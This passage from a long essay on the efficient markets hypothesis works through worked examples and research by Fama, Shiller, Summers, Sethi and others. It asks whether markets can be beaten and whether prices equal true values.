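An investor who acts on a mistaken view can lose more than this. Suppose the market could just as well be underpriced, with returns 1.7 points above normal instead of 1.7 points below. An investor who is certain it is overpriced and sells accordingly gains 0.18 per cent a year if right and loses 0.54 per cent if wrong. They need to be right three times out of four to match an investor who ignored the question. With a smaller bet they could be right less often and still break even, but overconfident people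 do not make smaller bets.

For a company about to issue shares, the same error is worth the full 20 per cent. If it sells new shares for £120 million, it gives the buyers claims on its future profits worth about £100 million, and its existing owners gain about £20 million. They don't have to wait for the price to fall or guess when it will. If the managers believed the price was right, they would see no reason to prefer issuing shares to borrowing, and might pass up the £20 million.

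A planner who treats market prices as true values can lose on the same scale. Suppose the stock market values a type of warehouse business at £120 million when it is worth £100 million, and a new one costs £110 million to build. A developer who goes by the market price builds one and loses £10 million. The developer would approve every such project that costs between £100 million and £120 million, and all of them would lose money.

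The next table gives the cost of other errors under the same assumptions.

| Price above value | Part of the gap that closes in a year | Effect on the year's return | Yearly cost to an investor who ignores it | Error for someone who reads the price as the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | a tenth | −1.7% | 0.18% | 20% |
| 50% | a tenth | −3.3% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 100% | a tenth | −5.0% | 1.6% | 100% |
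| 20% | half | −8.3% | 4.5% | 20% |

Even when the price is twice the value, the limit of Black's definition, ignoring the error costs the investor about as much as an expensive fund manager's fee. The speed of the correction matters more to the investor than the size of the error. Knowing about a 20 per cent gap is worth 25 times as much if half of it closes in a year as it is if a tenth does. Slow corrections are worse for a planner, because people rely on the wrong price for longer. Lasting errors can therefore make a market very hard to beat, even though they also make it a bad guide to what to build.

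### Sumner's request for a better model

The economist Scott Sumner defends the hypothesis on almost exactly Friedman's terms. In *Are there any good arguments against the EMH?* (2012), he says that hardly any economic model is precisely true, and that this one is useful while its rivals are nearly worthless. He had not found a model that would let him beat the stock market. He had begun to favor Robert Shiller's, which compares share prices with long-run earnings, but it then failed to predict the large rise of 2009 to 2011.

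Sumner dismisses the saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. He says a sensible investor would spread the bets over many years, so if markets were inefficient, some funds should earn above-normal returns by exploiting the inefficiency. The 20 per cent example shows why such funds might be hard to find even in a badly mispriced market. A patient fund that knew about the error for certain would earn an extra 0.18 per cent a year before fees, which is too little to detect in its results when the market swings by 16 per cent a year. The shortage of successful funds is therefore good evidence that savers should not look for one, but weak evidence that the market is correctly priced.

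Sumner's 2014 article for Econlib answers a reader who asked what the hypothesis was useful for. It compares the hypothesis with supply and demand, a model economists apply to everything from haircuts to cars. Strictly, a supply curve exists only if no firm can influence the price it charges, but most laundries and pizza shops could charge 5 per cent more and keep many of their customers. Sumner considers market efficiency the more accurate model, and says that anyone who calls it untrue should also say whether supply and demand is true.

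He then lists its uses. Ordinary investors should buy index funds. Economists should forecast inflation from bond prices instead of their own statistical models. Financial regulators should listen when a whistleblower reports a hedge fund with impossibly good returns, as they failed to do with Bernard Madoff's fraud. Regulators and central banks should not try to identify bubbles.

The advice to investors and the warning about Madoff need only the no-easy-profit claim. The advice about bubbles needs more than that, but it holds if prices are close to value or if officials are so bad at spotting errors that they would do better not to try. Sumner's demand for a model that beats the market does not settle either point, because a model could identify overpricing correctly even if trading on it earned very little.

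Weak evidence of overpricing can also matter to a planner even when it is worth almost nothing to a trader. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the market is 20 per cent too high and a 75 per cent chance that it is right. For an investor with £10,000, adjusting for this is worth about £1 a year. But the developer should now value the warehouse business at £115 million instead of £120 million, and turn down any project that costs more than £115 million.

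In the Chicago debate, Thaler drew a similar conclusion about housing. He would have raised lending requirements in places like Las Vegas and Scottsdale, Arizona, where prices looked high and buyers expected them to keep rising, but only gently, because he did not think policymakers could know what would happen. Fama said that policymakers who intervened would almost surely do more harm than good. They disagreed about how well policymakers would intervene, and the accuracy of prices cannot settle that. If officials would do a bad job, it could be sensible to leave a mispriced market alone, much as overconfidence makes it sensible for savers to buy index funds.

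### When nearly true premises give false conclusions

Simon proposed replacing Friedman's principle with one he called "continuity of approximation", which says that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately correct. On this view, Galileo could reason about a vacuum because real conditions are sometimes close enough to one. Applying the principle requires working out how close is close enough, and the economist Robert Waldmann, writing on the blog Angry Bear, accuses his profession of skipping that step.

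In *What is a Good Approximation?* (2010), Waldmann separates two meanings of "a reasonable approximation". Economists may mean that it takes subtle evidence to show that a claim is false, or that the claim's implications are nearly true even if the claim is not exactly true. Anybody who relies on the claim needs the second to hold, and it does not follow from the first. Waldmann grants that in standard models of the whole economy, perfect efficiency in the use of information implies that investment goes to the right places, but near-perfect efficiency does not. He points out that nobody can detect an abnormal return of about 1 per cent a year, because nobody knows exactly how to adjust for risk, yet an error of that size can be the difference between an efficient use of resources and a grossly inefficient one.

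A standard formula for valuing shares shows how. If a share's next yearly dividend is $D$, its dividends grow at a rate $g$ for ever, and investors require a return of $r$, they will pay

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

Suppose a share pays a dividend of £3 that will grow by 2 per cent a year, and investors want a return of 5 per cent. The share is worth £3 ÷ 0.03, or £100. If investors wrongly expect growth of 3 per cent and never correct the mistake, they pay £3 ÷ 0.02, or £150. They then earn 2 per cent a year from dividends and 2 per cent from growth, a total of 4 per cent instead of the 5 they wanted. Returns are within 1 percentage point of normal, so the no-easy-profit claim is very nearly true even though the price is 50 per cent too high.

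Simon's principle holds in this example, because a small enough error in the return gives a small error in the price. But the return would have to be within about a quarter of a percentage point of normal to keep the price within 10 per cent of value. Waldmann makes the stronger claim that in some economic models the conclusion can fail completely however small the error in the premise. The case against reading share prices as values does not depend on that claim.

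Early writing on efficiency moved, without much comment, from the claim that there are no easy profits to the claim that prices are right. Sethi (2010), in *The Invincible Markets Hypothesis*, quotes Fama's 1965 statement that the price in an efficient market will be a good estimate of a share's "intrinsic value". He also quotes the opening of Fama's 1970 review, which describes the ideal market as one whose prices give accurate signals for allocating resources. Sethi accepts the no-easy-profit claim as a reasonable approximation for short-term forecasts but rejects the right-price claim. He suggests his title as a more honest name for the hypothesis, because a market can be nearly unbeatable even if its prices are wrong. Farmer, in *Why financial markets are inefficient*, similarly sees strong reasons to believe that traders use up every opportunity for easy profit, but no reason except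 chance why this should lead to an efficient use of resources.

Sumner objected to Sethi that if nobody can profit from the gap between price and value, the gap must never tend to close, and so must grow without limit. Sethi replied that he had not claimed this. He said that prices follow value fairly well over long periods, but that attempts to time the correction can be disastrous. The index at 120 supports his view, since its gap closes steadily but still offers a trader almost nothing in any one year.

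### What would make it a bad rule

Critics can fairly complain that "useful, not true" lets a defender dismiss any evidence. Sethi reports the writer Justin Fox's charge that defenders have been defining efficiency down, from the claim that prices are accurate to the more modest claim that nobody can tell where markets are going. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Ball, 2009), a sympathetic account, says that market efficiency has major limitations "like all good theories", but this gives people little to rely on until somebody says where the limitations are.

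When Walker asked whether the hypothesis was a tautology, Fama said no, "because I can contradict it". His example was *momentum*, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well briefly. He called it a violation of market efficiency and a big embarrassment, but also a curiosity item, because it is so brief that nobody seems able to make money from it. These descriptions are consistent if they refer to different claims, since momentum counts against the strict claim even if nobody profits from it, but counts against the no-easy-profit claim only if somebody does. Pointing to the lack of profit is evasive only when a defender uses it to argue that prices are right.

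Fama told Walker that he would never use the capital asset pricing model, which explains a share's expected return by how strongly the share moves with the market as a whole. He called it a brilliant insight whose applications are basically gone, since its measure of risk does not predict returns. The efficient markets hypothesis should also be judged separately for each use and dropped where it fails.

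The hypothesis would become a bad rule for an ordinary investor if somebody found a strategy that did better after costs and allowing for risk. Brown adds that the strategy must use only information available when the trades are made. It would also have to be simple enough for such an investor to follow, and keep working after other people had heard of it. With the volatility and risk aversion used above, a forecast would have to put expected returns about 4 percentage points above or below normal to be worth 1 per cent a year. A cheap way to recognise skilled fund managers in advance would also make the hypothesis a bad rule.

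For a company or a regulator, the hypothesis would be a poor approximation if someone found a way of valuing assets that predicted later profits or rents better than market prices do, even if it made nobody rich. If such a method had shown in advance that the share at £150 would pay dividends that justified a price of only £100, trusting the market price would have been a mistake, even if short sellers had lost money.

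A high price may instead mean that investors will accept a lower return. Fama said in the Chicago debate that investors' dislike of risk changes dramatically over time, and that prices change with it. Investors who correctly expect the dividend to grow by 2 per cent, and are content with a return of 4 per cent, will also pay £150. In that case £150 is the right price, even though the price, dividends and later returns are the same as when investors misjudged growth.

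## Why tests cannot settle whether prices are right

The joint-hypothesis problem makes the £150 share hard to judge, since its record could reflect either a wrong price or a lower normal return. Fama wrote in 1991 that, because of this problem, economists would probably never measure precisely how efficient markets are.

### Why cheap shares have done well

*Value stocks* are shares with low prices relative to the company's profits or to the net assets in its accounts. Over the long run they have returned more than expensive *growth stocks*, and the capital asset pricing model does not explain the difference. Some academics concluded that the model had left out a kind of risk, and others concluded that investors had made mistakes. Cliff Asness and John Liew, former students of Fama's who run value strategies professionally, described this disagreement in Institutional Investor in 2014.

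Suppose a dull company pays a dividend of £5 a year for ever and its shares sell for £50, a return of 10 per cent. The standard model puts the normal return at 8 per cent, which would make the shares worth £62.50. Perhaps the shares are riskier than the model allows, and 10 per cent is a fair return for the risk. Or perhaps 8 per cent is the right return, but investors wrongly expect a dividend of only £4, and £4 ÷ 0.08 is also £50. Or investors might judge both the dividend and the risk correctly but want an extra 2 per cent because they don't like owning dull companies. The price, the dividends and the returns are the same in all three cases, so a researcher could tell them apart only by knowing what investors expected and how much they minded the risk.

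In the Chicago Booth Review debate, Fama favored risk as the explanation for value stocks' high returns. The returns from buying value stocks and selling growth stocks short turned out to vary widely, though early critics had expected high returns with little variation. Asness and Liew experienced this in the late 1990s, when cheap shares became cheaper together across industries. Investors can't diversify away a risk like that, so they might well demand payment for it. But a wave of irrational enthusiasm for technology companies would also have hurt all the cheap shares at once. Fama conceded that someone still has to explain why investors want extra return for this particular source of variation, and he found none of the previous 20 years' attempts convincing.

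Thaler agreed that the bet is dangerous, and said a hedge fund making it would have gone out of business in the late 1990s. But he has looked hard for a way in which value companies are riskier and has not found one. He thinks they "look scary", and that investors underprice them as a result. Fama replied that people may simply dislike them. He preferred this explanation to error because people should eventually correct their errors, whereas their tastes can last forever. Thaler asked about someone who likes $20 bills so much that they would trade $100 for four of them. Fama said that this was an arbitrage, while preferring value stocks to growth stocks is more like preferring apples to oranges.

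If taste explains the dull company's low share price, investors are rational but the price is wrong, because the shares sell for £12.50 less than their payments and risk justify. Asness and Liew would not call a market efficient if it accurately reflected completely unreasonable desires. They also wonder why no firm sells the opposite of a value fund. If value stocks carry a real risk, some investors should be willing to accept lower returns to insure against it. They guess that risk plays a significant role at most times, but that at others, such as early 2000, the extra return seems to come more from error.

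Investors' reactions to published research also offer some evidence on whether extra returns come from mispricing or risk. Investors who learn that shares are underpriced should buy them, which reduces the extra return, whereas learning that the shares are risky should lead them to sell, which increases it. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compared patterns that published papers had attributed to risk with patterns from a mechanical search through 29,000 accounting-based strategies. After the original sample periods ended, the risk-based patterns earned no more than the mechanical ones. This counts somewhat against risk as a general explanation, but the papers may have attributed the wrong patterns to risk. Fama called the dispute over value stocks "unresolvable", and Thaler said he pretty much agreed.

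### Errors too slow to detect

Even a researcher who knew the normal return exactly could miss enormous errors, as Summers (1986) showed in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?* Let $p_t$ be the logarithm of the price, $p^*_t$ the logarithm of true value and $u_t$ the error:

$$p_t = p^*_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \alpha u_{t-1} + v_t$$

Each month a fraction $\alpha$ of the old error survives, and a new random mistake $v_t$ adds to it or offsets it. News about value, $\varepsilon_t$, also moves the price. The return above normal is therefore

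$$z_t = \varepsilon_t + u_t - u_{t-1}$$

Because errors tend to shrink, a month in which the price rose by mistake is slightly more likely to come before a fall. This makes successive returns negatively correlated, and the usual test of weak-form efficiency looks for such a correlation. Errors $k$ months apart have a correlation of $\alpha^k$. Successive changes in the error therefore have a covariance of $(2\alpha - \alpha^2 - 1)\sigma_u^2$, which equals $-(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_u^2$. Dividing by the variance of returns gives their autocorrelation:

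$$\rho = -\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_u^2}{2(1-\alpha)\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the typical size of the error and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the monthly volatility of value itself. Suppose prices are typically wrong by 30 per cent, value moves by 5 per cent a month, and $\alpha$ is 0.98, so that half of any error disappears in about three years. Then

$$\rho = -\frac{0.0004 \times 0.09}{0.04 \times 0.09 + 0.0025} = -\frac{0.000036}{0.0061} \approx -0.006$$

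With $n$ months of data, chance alone produces autocorrelations of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in either direction. Researchers usually want an estimate twice that size (a *t-statistic* of 2) before they take it seriously. Reaching that threshold here requires about 115,000 months of data, or more than 9,500 years, even though pricing errors cause 59 per cent of the monthly variation in returns.

Summers assumed a pricing error of 28 per cent and a less volatile true value, and got an autocorrelation of −0.008. With fifty years of monthly data, the standard error is about 0.04, five times as large. He calculated that a researcher would need just over 5,000 years of data for an even chance of rejecting efficiency. Even a researcher who could observe the true value and test whether prices moved towards it would have only about an even chance with 50 years of data. When the market was 28 per cent too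 low, the expected extra return would be 0.56 per cent a month, while returns vary by about 6 per cent a month. The extra return adds up to about 6 per cent over a year, which is worth having, but an investor would need to know the true value to earn it.

The quick reaction of prices to news does not show that prices are right either. Researchers who study announcements need hardly any model of risk, because the normal return over a day is tiny, so Fama considers these studies the most direct evidence on efficiency. But suppose a share worth £100 sells for £150, and the company announces a contract that makes the share worth 10 per cent more. The price immediately rises by the right percentage, to £165, but the share is now worth £110 and is still 50 per cent overpriced.

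Robert Stambaugh, commenting on Summers's paper, pointed out that slow errors should show up in returns measured over several years, because they have time to reverse. In the example above, the correlation between one five-year return and the next is about −0.16. That is much easier to detect than −0.006, but reaching a t-statistic of 2 would still take 155 separate five-year periods, or nearly 800 years. Fama and Kenneth French found correlations of −0.25 to −0.4 over three to five years in American data for 1926–1985, but the strong pattern disappeared when they left out the years before 1941.

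Fama said in the Chicago debate that such tests find no temporary variation in prices. With a century or so of data, they could easily miss it. His 1991 review also cites French and Richard Roll, who compared daily returns with returns over periods of up to six months and estimated that temporary errors account for about 4 per cent of the daily variance of a typical share's returns. The same comparison in the example above would give an estimate of about 3 per cent, because few of the errors reverse within six months.

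None of this proves that large pricing errors exist. Summers argued that they do, citing closed-end funds and the high premiums that companies pay in takeovers, but he accepted that it is extremely hard to beat the market with public information. He thought both could be true because if economists with decades of data can't detect the errors, speculators will struggle to find them too. Those who do find them will bet cautiously because the market may move against them for years.

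### Prices and later dividends

Shiller avoided the weakness of return tests by comparing the level of prices with the dividends that followed. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, worked out what American shares would have been worth each year since 1871 to somebody who knew all their future dividends. He adjusted for inflation and long-run growth and assumed that investors always require the same return. If the actual price $p$ is the best forecast of this perfect-foresight value $p^*$, the forecast error $e = p^* - p$ must be uncorrelated with the price, since otherwise investors could improve the forecast. It follows that

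$$\operatorname{Var}(p^*) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{Var}(e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma(p) \le \sigma(p^*)$$

A good weather forecaster's predictions also vary no more than the actual temperature does. A forecaster who knew nothing would predict the average temperature every day, and more knowledge would bring the predictions closer to the actual temperature, until they matched it exactly for a forecaster who knew everything.

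Share prices broke this rule by a wide margin. In the index that Shiller followed from 1871 to 1979, the standard deviation was 50.1 for prices and 9.0 for the perfect-foresight value. In a second set of shares, from 1928 to 1979, prices varied thirteen times as much as they should have. During the Great Depression, dividends in the main index were 10 to 25 per cent below their long-run path in only four years, a shortfall far too small to justify the crash of 1929 to 1932.

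Investors in 1932, however, could not have known that dividends would return to the long-run path, which Shiller drew with data up to 1979. This is one of the main statistical objections to his test. His inequality describes how prices and values would vary across all possible histories, but he had only one. A long record can stand in for many histories if dividends keep returning to a fixed path. If they do not return to such a path, prices in a single record can easily vary more than the perfect-foresight value, even when investors forecast as well as possible. Shiller acknowledged that investors might have feared disasters that never came, but he doubted that such fears could be justified after a century without one.

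Reasonable changes in expected growth can move prices a long way. The formula $P = D/(r-g)$ values a share with a £3 dividend at £100 if investors want a return ($r$) of 5 per cent and expect dividend growth ($g$) of 2 per cent. If they expect growth of 2.5 per cent instead, the value is £120, and if they expect 1.5 per cent, it is £86. Barsky and De Long (1992) found that the market's long swings over the twentieth century match the valuations an investor would have reached by projecting past dividend growth forward. They argue that this method was sensible for investors who did not know the long-run growth rate, which economists could not estimate precisely even at the end of the century.

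*Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* (Anghel and Caraiani, 2021) repeated Shiller's analysis for 1963 to 2018. Prices still varied far more than the model allows, but the excess was a third smaller than in the period Shiller studied.

In the Chicago debate, Fama replied that Shiller had assumed constant expected returns, when "we know there is a ton of variation" in them. He argued that investors are more averse to risk in bad times, so they demand higher returns and pay lower prices. In the formula, a lasting rise in the required return from 5 to 6 per cent cuts the value from £100 to £75. The market fell by about the same proportion between the close on Thursday 15 October 1987 and the close on the following Monday. Thaler considers that fall irrational, because nothing had happened to make the world economy worth 25 per cent less. Fama said people were talking about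 a recession, which never came.

Shiller had anticipated the reply in 1981 and calculated that required returns would have had to range from about −4 to 13.5 per cent a year after inflation to explain the price swings in his main index. He thought that implausible, but he also admitted that nobody can test the model if required returns can vary without limit, because some series of required returns will fit any prices. Fama said it is very difficult to define how much variation would be too much. Asness and Liew find changing required returns a plausible explanation in general but hard to apply to 1999 and 2000, when investors would have had to be content with unusually low returns on very expensive shares.

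### Black's factor of two

Nobody can measure the error in most prices, so one of the best-known estimates of it is openly a guess. In *Noise*, Black (1986) thought that prices in almost all markets were within a factor of two of value at least 90 per cent of the time. He called the factor of two arbitrary and defended it only as intuitively reasonable.

He argued that some people trade on *noise*, worthless information that they mistake for useful information. They push prices away from value, and better-informed traders push prices back. As the gap widens, more of the informed traders join in with larger bets, and some may launch takeovers, so prices don't drift away forever. But informed traders can't be sure that their own information isn't noise or already in the price, so they never bet enough to close the gap.

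Black's standard was that prices be within a factor of two of value 90 per cent of the time. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that corresponds to a typical error of about 42 per cent. Summers's typical error of about 30 per cent would put prices within a factor of two about 98 per cent of the time, so Black would have called Summers's market efficient, though Summers used it as an example of gross inefficiency. *Black was right* (2017) defended the factor of two, but every such estimate has to infer value from something observable, so it depends on a model of what investors should pay.

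### Patterns visible only in hindsight

Researchers can also mistake investors' ignorance for error. Franzoni gives an example, based on work by Jonathan Lewellen and Jay Shanken, in which investors have to learn a company's average dividend from experience. Suppose the true average is £5, and the first four dividends also average £5. At a required return of 5 per cent, the shares sell for £100. The fifth dividend is £7.50, which raises the average so far to £5.50 and the price to £110. Later dividends average £5 again, and the price drifts back down. A researcher with 50 years of data will find that returns were poor after a lucky dividend, but investors in the fifth year could not have known it was luck.

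Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel (2022) extend this idea to investors who have a great many variables to learn from. In their model, as Franzoni explains it, the number of company characteristics that might predict profits is comparable to the number of companies. Investors then can't tell from the data how much each characteristic matters, so sensible ones shrink every estimate towards zero. If the correct weight on a measure of profitability is 1, they may give it only 0.6. Profitable companies then tend to do better than investors expected, and a researcher later finds that their shares earned unusually high returns.

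Investors also can't tell coincidences from real patterns. With 100 characteristics to choose from, companies with some combination of them, such as small size and heavy investment, will always have done well by luck. Investors pay a little too much for shares that fit the pattern, and those shares disappoint when the luck isn't repeated. In the next period, a different combination does well by chance. A researcher who tests all the characteristics together over the whole history will find strong evidence that returns were predictable, even though investors used everything they knew and nobody could have profited from these patterns at the time.

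According to this theory, such patterns should vanish when researchers test them *out-of-sample*, on data they did not use to find them. Most published patterns have not vanished so quickly. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that they kept 74 per cent of their average return in the first three years after the original samples ended. Learning is therefore unlikely to explain most of them. It is a particularly weak explanation for value stocks, because coincidences link high returns to a different mix of characteristics each time, but the same simple measures of cheapness have worked for decades and in many countries.

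A pattern that fails on new data may still have been real. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) shows that when a forecasting model has very many variables, errors in estimating their effects can hide most of the predictability. But if nobody could estimate the pattern well enough to forecast with it, nobody could have traded on it either. A failed forecast is therefore better evidence that easy profits don't exist than that prices are right.

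### Predicting the end of a bubble

Fama applies the same standard to bubbles, which are easy to identify in hindsight. He wants evidence that people could have used at the time. In the Chicago debate he said that identifying a bubble means predicting that it will end, and that every attempt to do so had failed. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and the market then doubled before it fell.

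Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) took up his challenge in *Bubbles for Fama*. They searched American data from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, 21 of which were followed by a crash, which they defined as a fall of at least 40 per cent from some point within the next two years.

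| Average return after the run-up | 21 that crashed | 19 that did not | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | −5% | +21% | +7% |
| Next two years | −42% | +46% | 0% |
| Next two years, compared with the market | −29% | +31% | 0% |

Fama was right about average returns, since an investor who avoided all 40 industries would have done no better over two years than the market. But the chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up, from 20 per cent after an industry beat the market by 50 percentage points to 53 per cent after 100 points and 80 per cent after 150. The two findings are compatible because the industries that did not crash kept rising. Even those that crashed gained another 30 per cent on average, over about six months, before they fell.

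Investors in the 40 industries had a roughly even chance of a crash and earned about 10 percentage points less over two years than they would have on safe government bills. If prices had fairly reflected the danger, these shares should have offered more than the safe rate. But 40 cases are too few to be sure of the average, and many come from the same episodes. Four, for example, were part of the technology boom of the late 1990s. The market as a whole also did just as badly after the run-ups.

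Greenwood and colleagues then looked for signs that distinguished the run-ups that ended badly from the rest. Returns tended to be lower when volatility had increased, companies had issued a lot of new shares, new companies had risen faster than old ones, or the price rise had accelerated. At least five signs remained significant after a correction for the number tested. Of 107 run-ups in 31 other countries, 53 ended in crashes, and volatility and share issues again helped to predict them. Many of these run-ups were part of the same technology and commodity booms, so they are only a partly independent check.

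This goes a long way towards meeting Fama's demand for a predictable decline, but he also defines a bubble as irrational, which is harder to show. Companies have good reason to issue shares when investors will accept low returns, so Fama's explanation also predicts low returns after heavy share issues. But it is harder to see why investors would willingly accept less than the safe rate on shares with an even chance of crashing.

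Predicting a crash is also much easier than profiting from it. Software shares met the criteria in March 1999, when a forecaster who knew these odds would have put the chance of a crash within two years at about 50 per cent. The shares rose another 59 per cent over the next 11 months, then fell to 36 per cent below their March 1999 level by March 2001. A short seller who bet on the crash in March 1999 would have been right, but only after losing more than half of the original stake.

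## How far returns can be predicted

If the normal return on shares never changed, the best forecast in an efficient market would be the historical average. Fama describes this as the working model behind the early tests. Researchers have since tried to beat the average using past returns, company accounts and economic statistics. They usually score a forecast by its R², the share of the variation in returns that it accounts for, and the scores are low. If the market's volatility is 4.62 per cent a month, a forecast with an R² of 1 per cent reduces the typical miss from 4.62 percentage points to 4.60. Even an improvement this small can be worth money if it is real and cheap to trade on.

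### Past returns

If each week's return is unrelated to the last, the variance of returns grows in proportion to time, so it is twice as large over two weeks as over one. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, built a test on this fact. Their *variance ratio* divides the variance of returns over $q$ periods by $q$ times the variance over one period:

$$VR(q) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_t + \dots + r_{t+q-1})}{q\,\operatorname{Var}(r_t)} = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{q-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{q}\right)\rho_k$$

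Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between returns $k$ periods apart. Over two weeks, the ratio is one plus the correlation between successive weeks. Suppose a portfolio has a weekly volatility of 2 per cent, which is a variance of 4. If the weeks are unrelated, the two-week variance will be 8. If it is 10.4 instead, the ratio is 10.4/8, or 1.3, and the correlation is 0.3, so good weeks tend to follow good weeks. A ratio below one means gains tend to reverse.

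Lo and MacKinlay used a version of the test that remains valid when volatility changes, because alternating calm and turbulent periods could otherwise cause false positives. The test compares returns only in pairs, so it can miss patterns like Fama's sequence of +1s and −1s.

They applied the test to 1,216 weeks of American returns, from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index that gave every share equal weight, the two-week ratio was 1.30. The correlation between successive weeks was 0.42 for a portfolio of the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for the largest fifth. For single shares, it averaged −0.03. A single share moves mostly because of news about that company, which is unrelated from one week to the next and largely cancels out in a portfolio. The movement that companies have in common remains, and it tended to continue.

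Part of the pattern comes from *stale prices*. An index uses the price of each share's last trade. If a small company's shares last trade at noon and good news about the economy arrives at three o'clock, large companies' prices rise that day and the small company's price rises the next. The index then seems to rise two days running, although nobody could have bought the small company's shares at the noon price after the news. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that if a tenth of shares fail to trade on a given day, stale prices produce a weekly correlation of only 0.02. If half fail to trade, which they considered quite unrealistic, the correlation is 0.17, well below 0.30.

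Jennifer Conrad and Gautam Kaul (1988), whose results Fama reports, reduced the problem of stale prices by measuring returns from one Wednesday to the next and using only shares that traded on both days. They found that the correlation between one week's return and the next was 0.09 for the largest tenth of companies and about 0.3 for portfolios of the smallest 40 per cent. Fama thought stale prices still explained some of this correlation, especially for small companies.

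Squaring these correlations gives the R² of a forecast based on last week's return alone, which is 0.8 per cent for the large companies and 9 per cent for the small ones. The second figure is very high for a weekly forecast, but the forecast would have been hard to profit from. Suppose the small-company portfolio has a weekly volatility of 2.5 per cent. After a week one standard deviation above average, the forecast for the next week is 0.75 percentage points higher than usual. To earn that extra return, a trader has to buy hundreds of thinly traded shares and sell them a week later. If buying and selling them costs 1 per cent in total, the extra return does not cover the cost.

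Most of the pattern has since faded. Hong, Linton and Zhang (2015), in *An investigation into multivariate variance ratio statistics*, extended the analysis to 2013 and found these two-week variance ratios:

| Companies | 1962–78 | 1978–94 | 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| Middle fifth | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Largest fifth | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.93 |

The fall from 1.43 to 1.21 for small companies is too large to be explained by chance. In the latest period, the ratios for medium-sized and large companies are statistically indistinguishable from 1. When Hong and colleagues also allowed the past returns of one group to predict another's, they still found some predictability, but the evidence for it was weaker than in earlier decades.

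The correlation between successive daily returns on whole indexes has changed sign. Baltussen, van Bekkum and Da (2018) report in *Indexing and Stock Market Serial Dependence Around the World* that it was around 0.05 from 1951, declined from the 1980s and turned negative in the 2000s. They found the same change across 20 major indexes in 15 countries and linked it to the growth of index funds, index futures and similar products, plausibly because investors who buy or sell a whole index at once move its price slightly too far, and the move reverses the next day. By the 2000s, a trader who expected rises to continue, as they had tended to in the older data, would have been betting the wrong way.

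Early estimates of predictability were much higher over periods of several years. Fama's 1991 review cites estimates that forecasts could account for as much as 40 per cent of the variance of returns over two to ten years. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because a slowly changing variable that predicts a slightly higher return this month also predicts one next month, and the small gains add up faster than the random swings. If the variable keeps 98 per cent of its value from month to month, a monthly R² of 0.5 per cent becomes about 5 per cent over a year. However, there are fewer separate long periods to test. Even with 115 years of data, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found only weak statistical evidence of reversals over two to eight years.

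### Forecasting the whole market

Other researchers have tried to predict the *equity premium*, the return on the market minus the safe interest rate, from dividends, interest rates, inflation and many other variables. By the early 2000s most economists thought some of these forecasts worked. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known variables with the same data and methods.

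They looked first at how well each variable fitted returns *in-sample*, over the whole period used to estimate its effect. They then imitated an investor who had to forecast as time went on. At each date they estimated the variable's effect from earlier data only, forecast the next return, and compared the error with that of the historical average up to then. The out-of-sample score is

$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE of the model}}{\text{MSE of the historical average}}$$

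where MSE is the mean squared error. A negative score means that the investor would have done better to use the average. Most of the variables failed. Many no longer fitted even in-sample, and several owed their earlier success to the oil shock of 1973–75. Welch and Goyal concluded that the models would not have helped an investor to time the market.

Critics replied that out-of-sample tests often reject relationships that are real. Suppose a variable truly accounts for 0.5 per cent of the variation in monthly returns. An investor has to estimate its effect from past data, and with $n$ months of data the estimation error lowers the out-of-sample R² by about $1/n$. With 200 months of data, this error cancels the whole benefit. With 20 years, the expected out-of-sample R² is still only about 0.1 per cent. Even an in-sample test would need about 800 months of data, or 67 years, for the variable's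 expected t-statistic to reach 2.

Welch and Goyal answered that the timing of the failures doesn't fit this explanation. Estimation error is worst early on, when there is little data, but the models did badly late in the sample, when there was the most data. That suggests the relationships had changed or had never existed. Either way, an investor who relied on them would have lost out.

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 newer variables from 26 papers along with the original 17. With data to the end of 2021, more than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in-sample, even though the data included the years those papers had studied. Half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample, leaving about nine of the 29 at most.

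The results for individual variables come from an earlier version of the study, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, which uses data to 2020. It gives 54 sets of results, some for the same variable over different periods, and the out-of-sample R² is negative in 38 of them. The next table shows some of the successes and some of the failures. The forecasts cover different lengths of time, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

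| Variable | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals (profits that companies have not yet received in cash) | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| Growth in consumer spending | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Business investment relative to existing capital | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Interest rate on Treasury bills | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Valuations of many groups of shares, combined | 3.8% | −2.2% |
| Dividends relative to prices | 0.1% | −0.1% |
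| Consumption relative to wealth and income | 0.2% | −11.6% |

The accruals result looks very strong, but it uses annual data, so half a century supplies only about 50 observations. The combined valuations had one of the strongest in-sample records of any monthly variable, yet out of sample they predicted returns less well than the historical average did. The in-sample column alone would not have been enough to identify which variables held up out of sample.

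### What a tiny R² is worth

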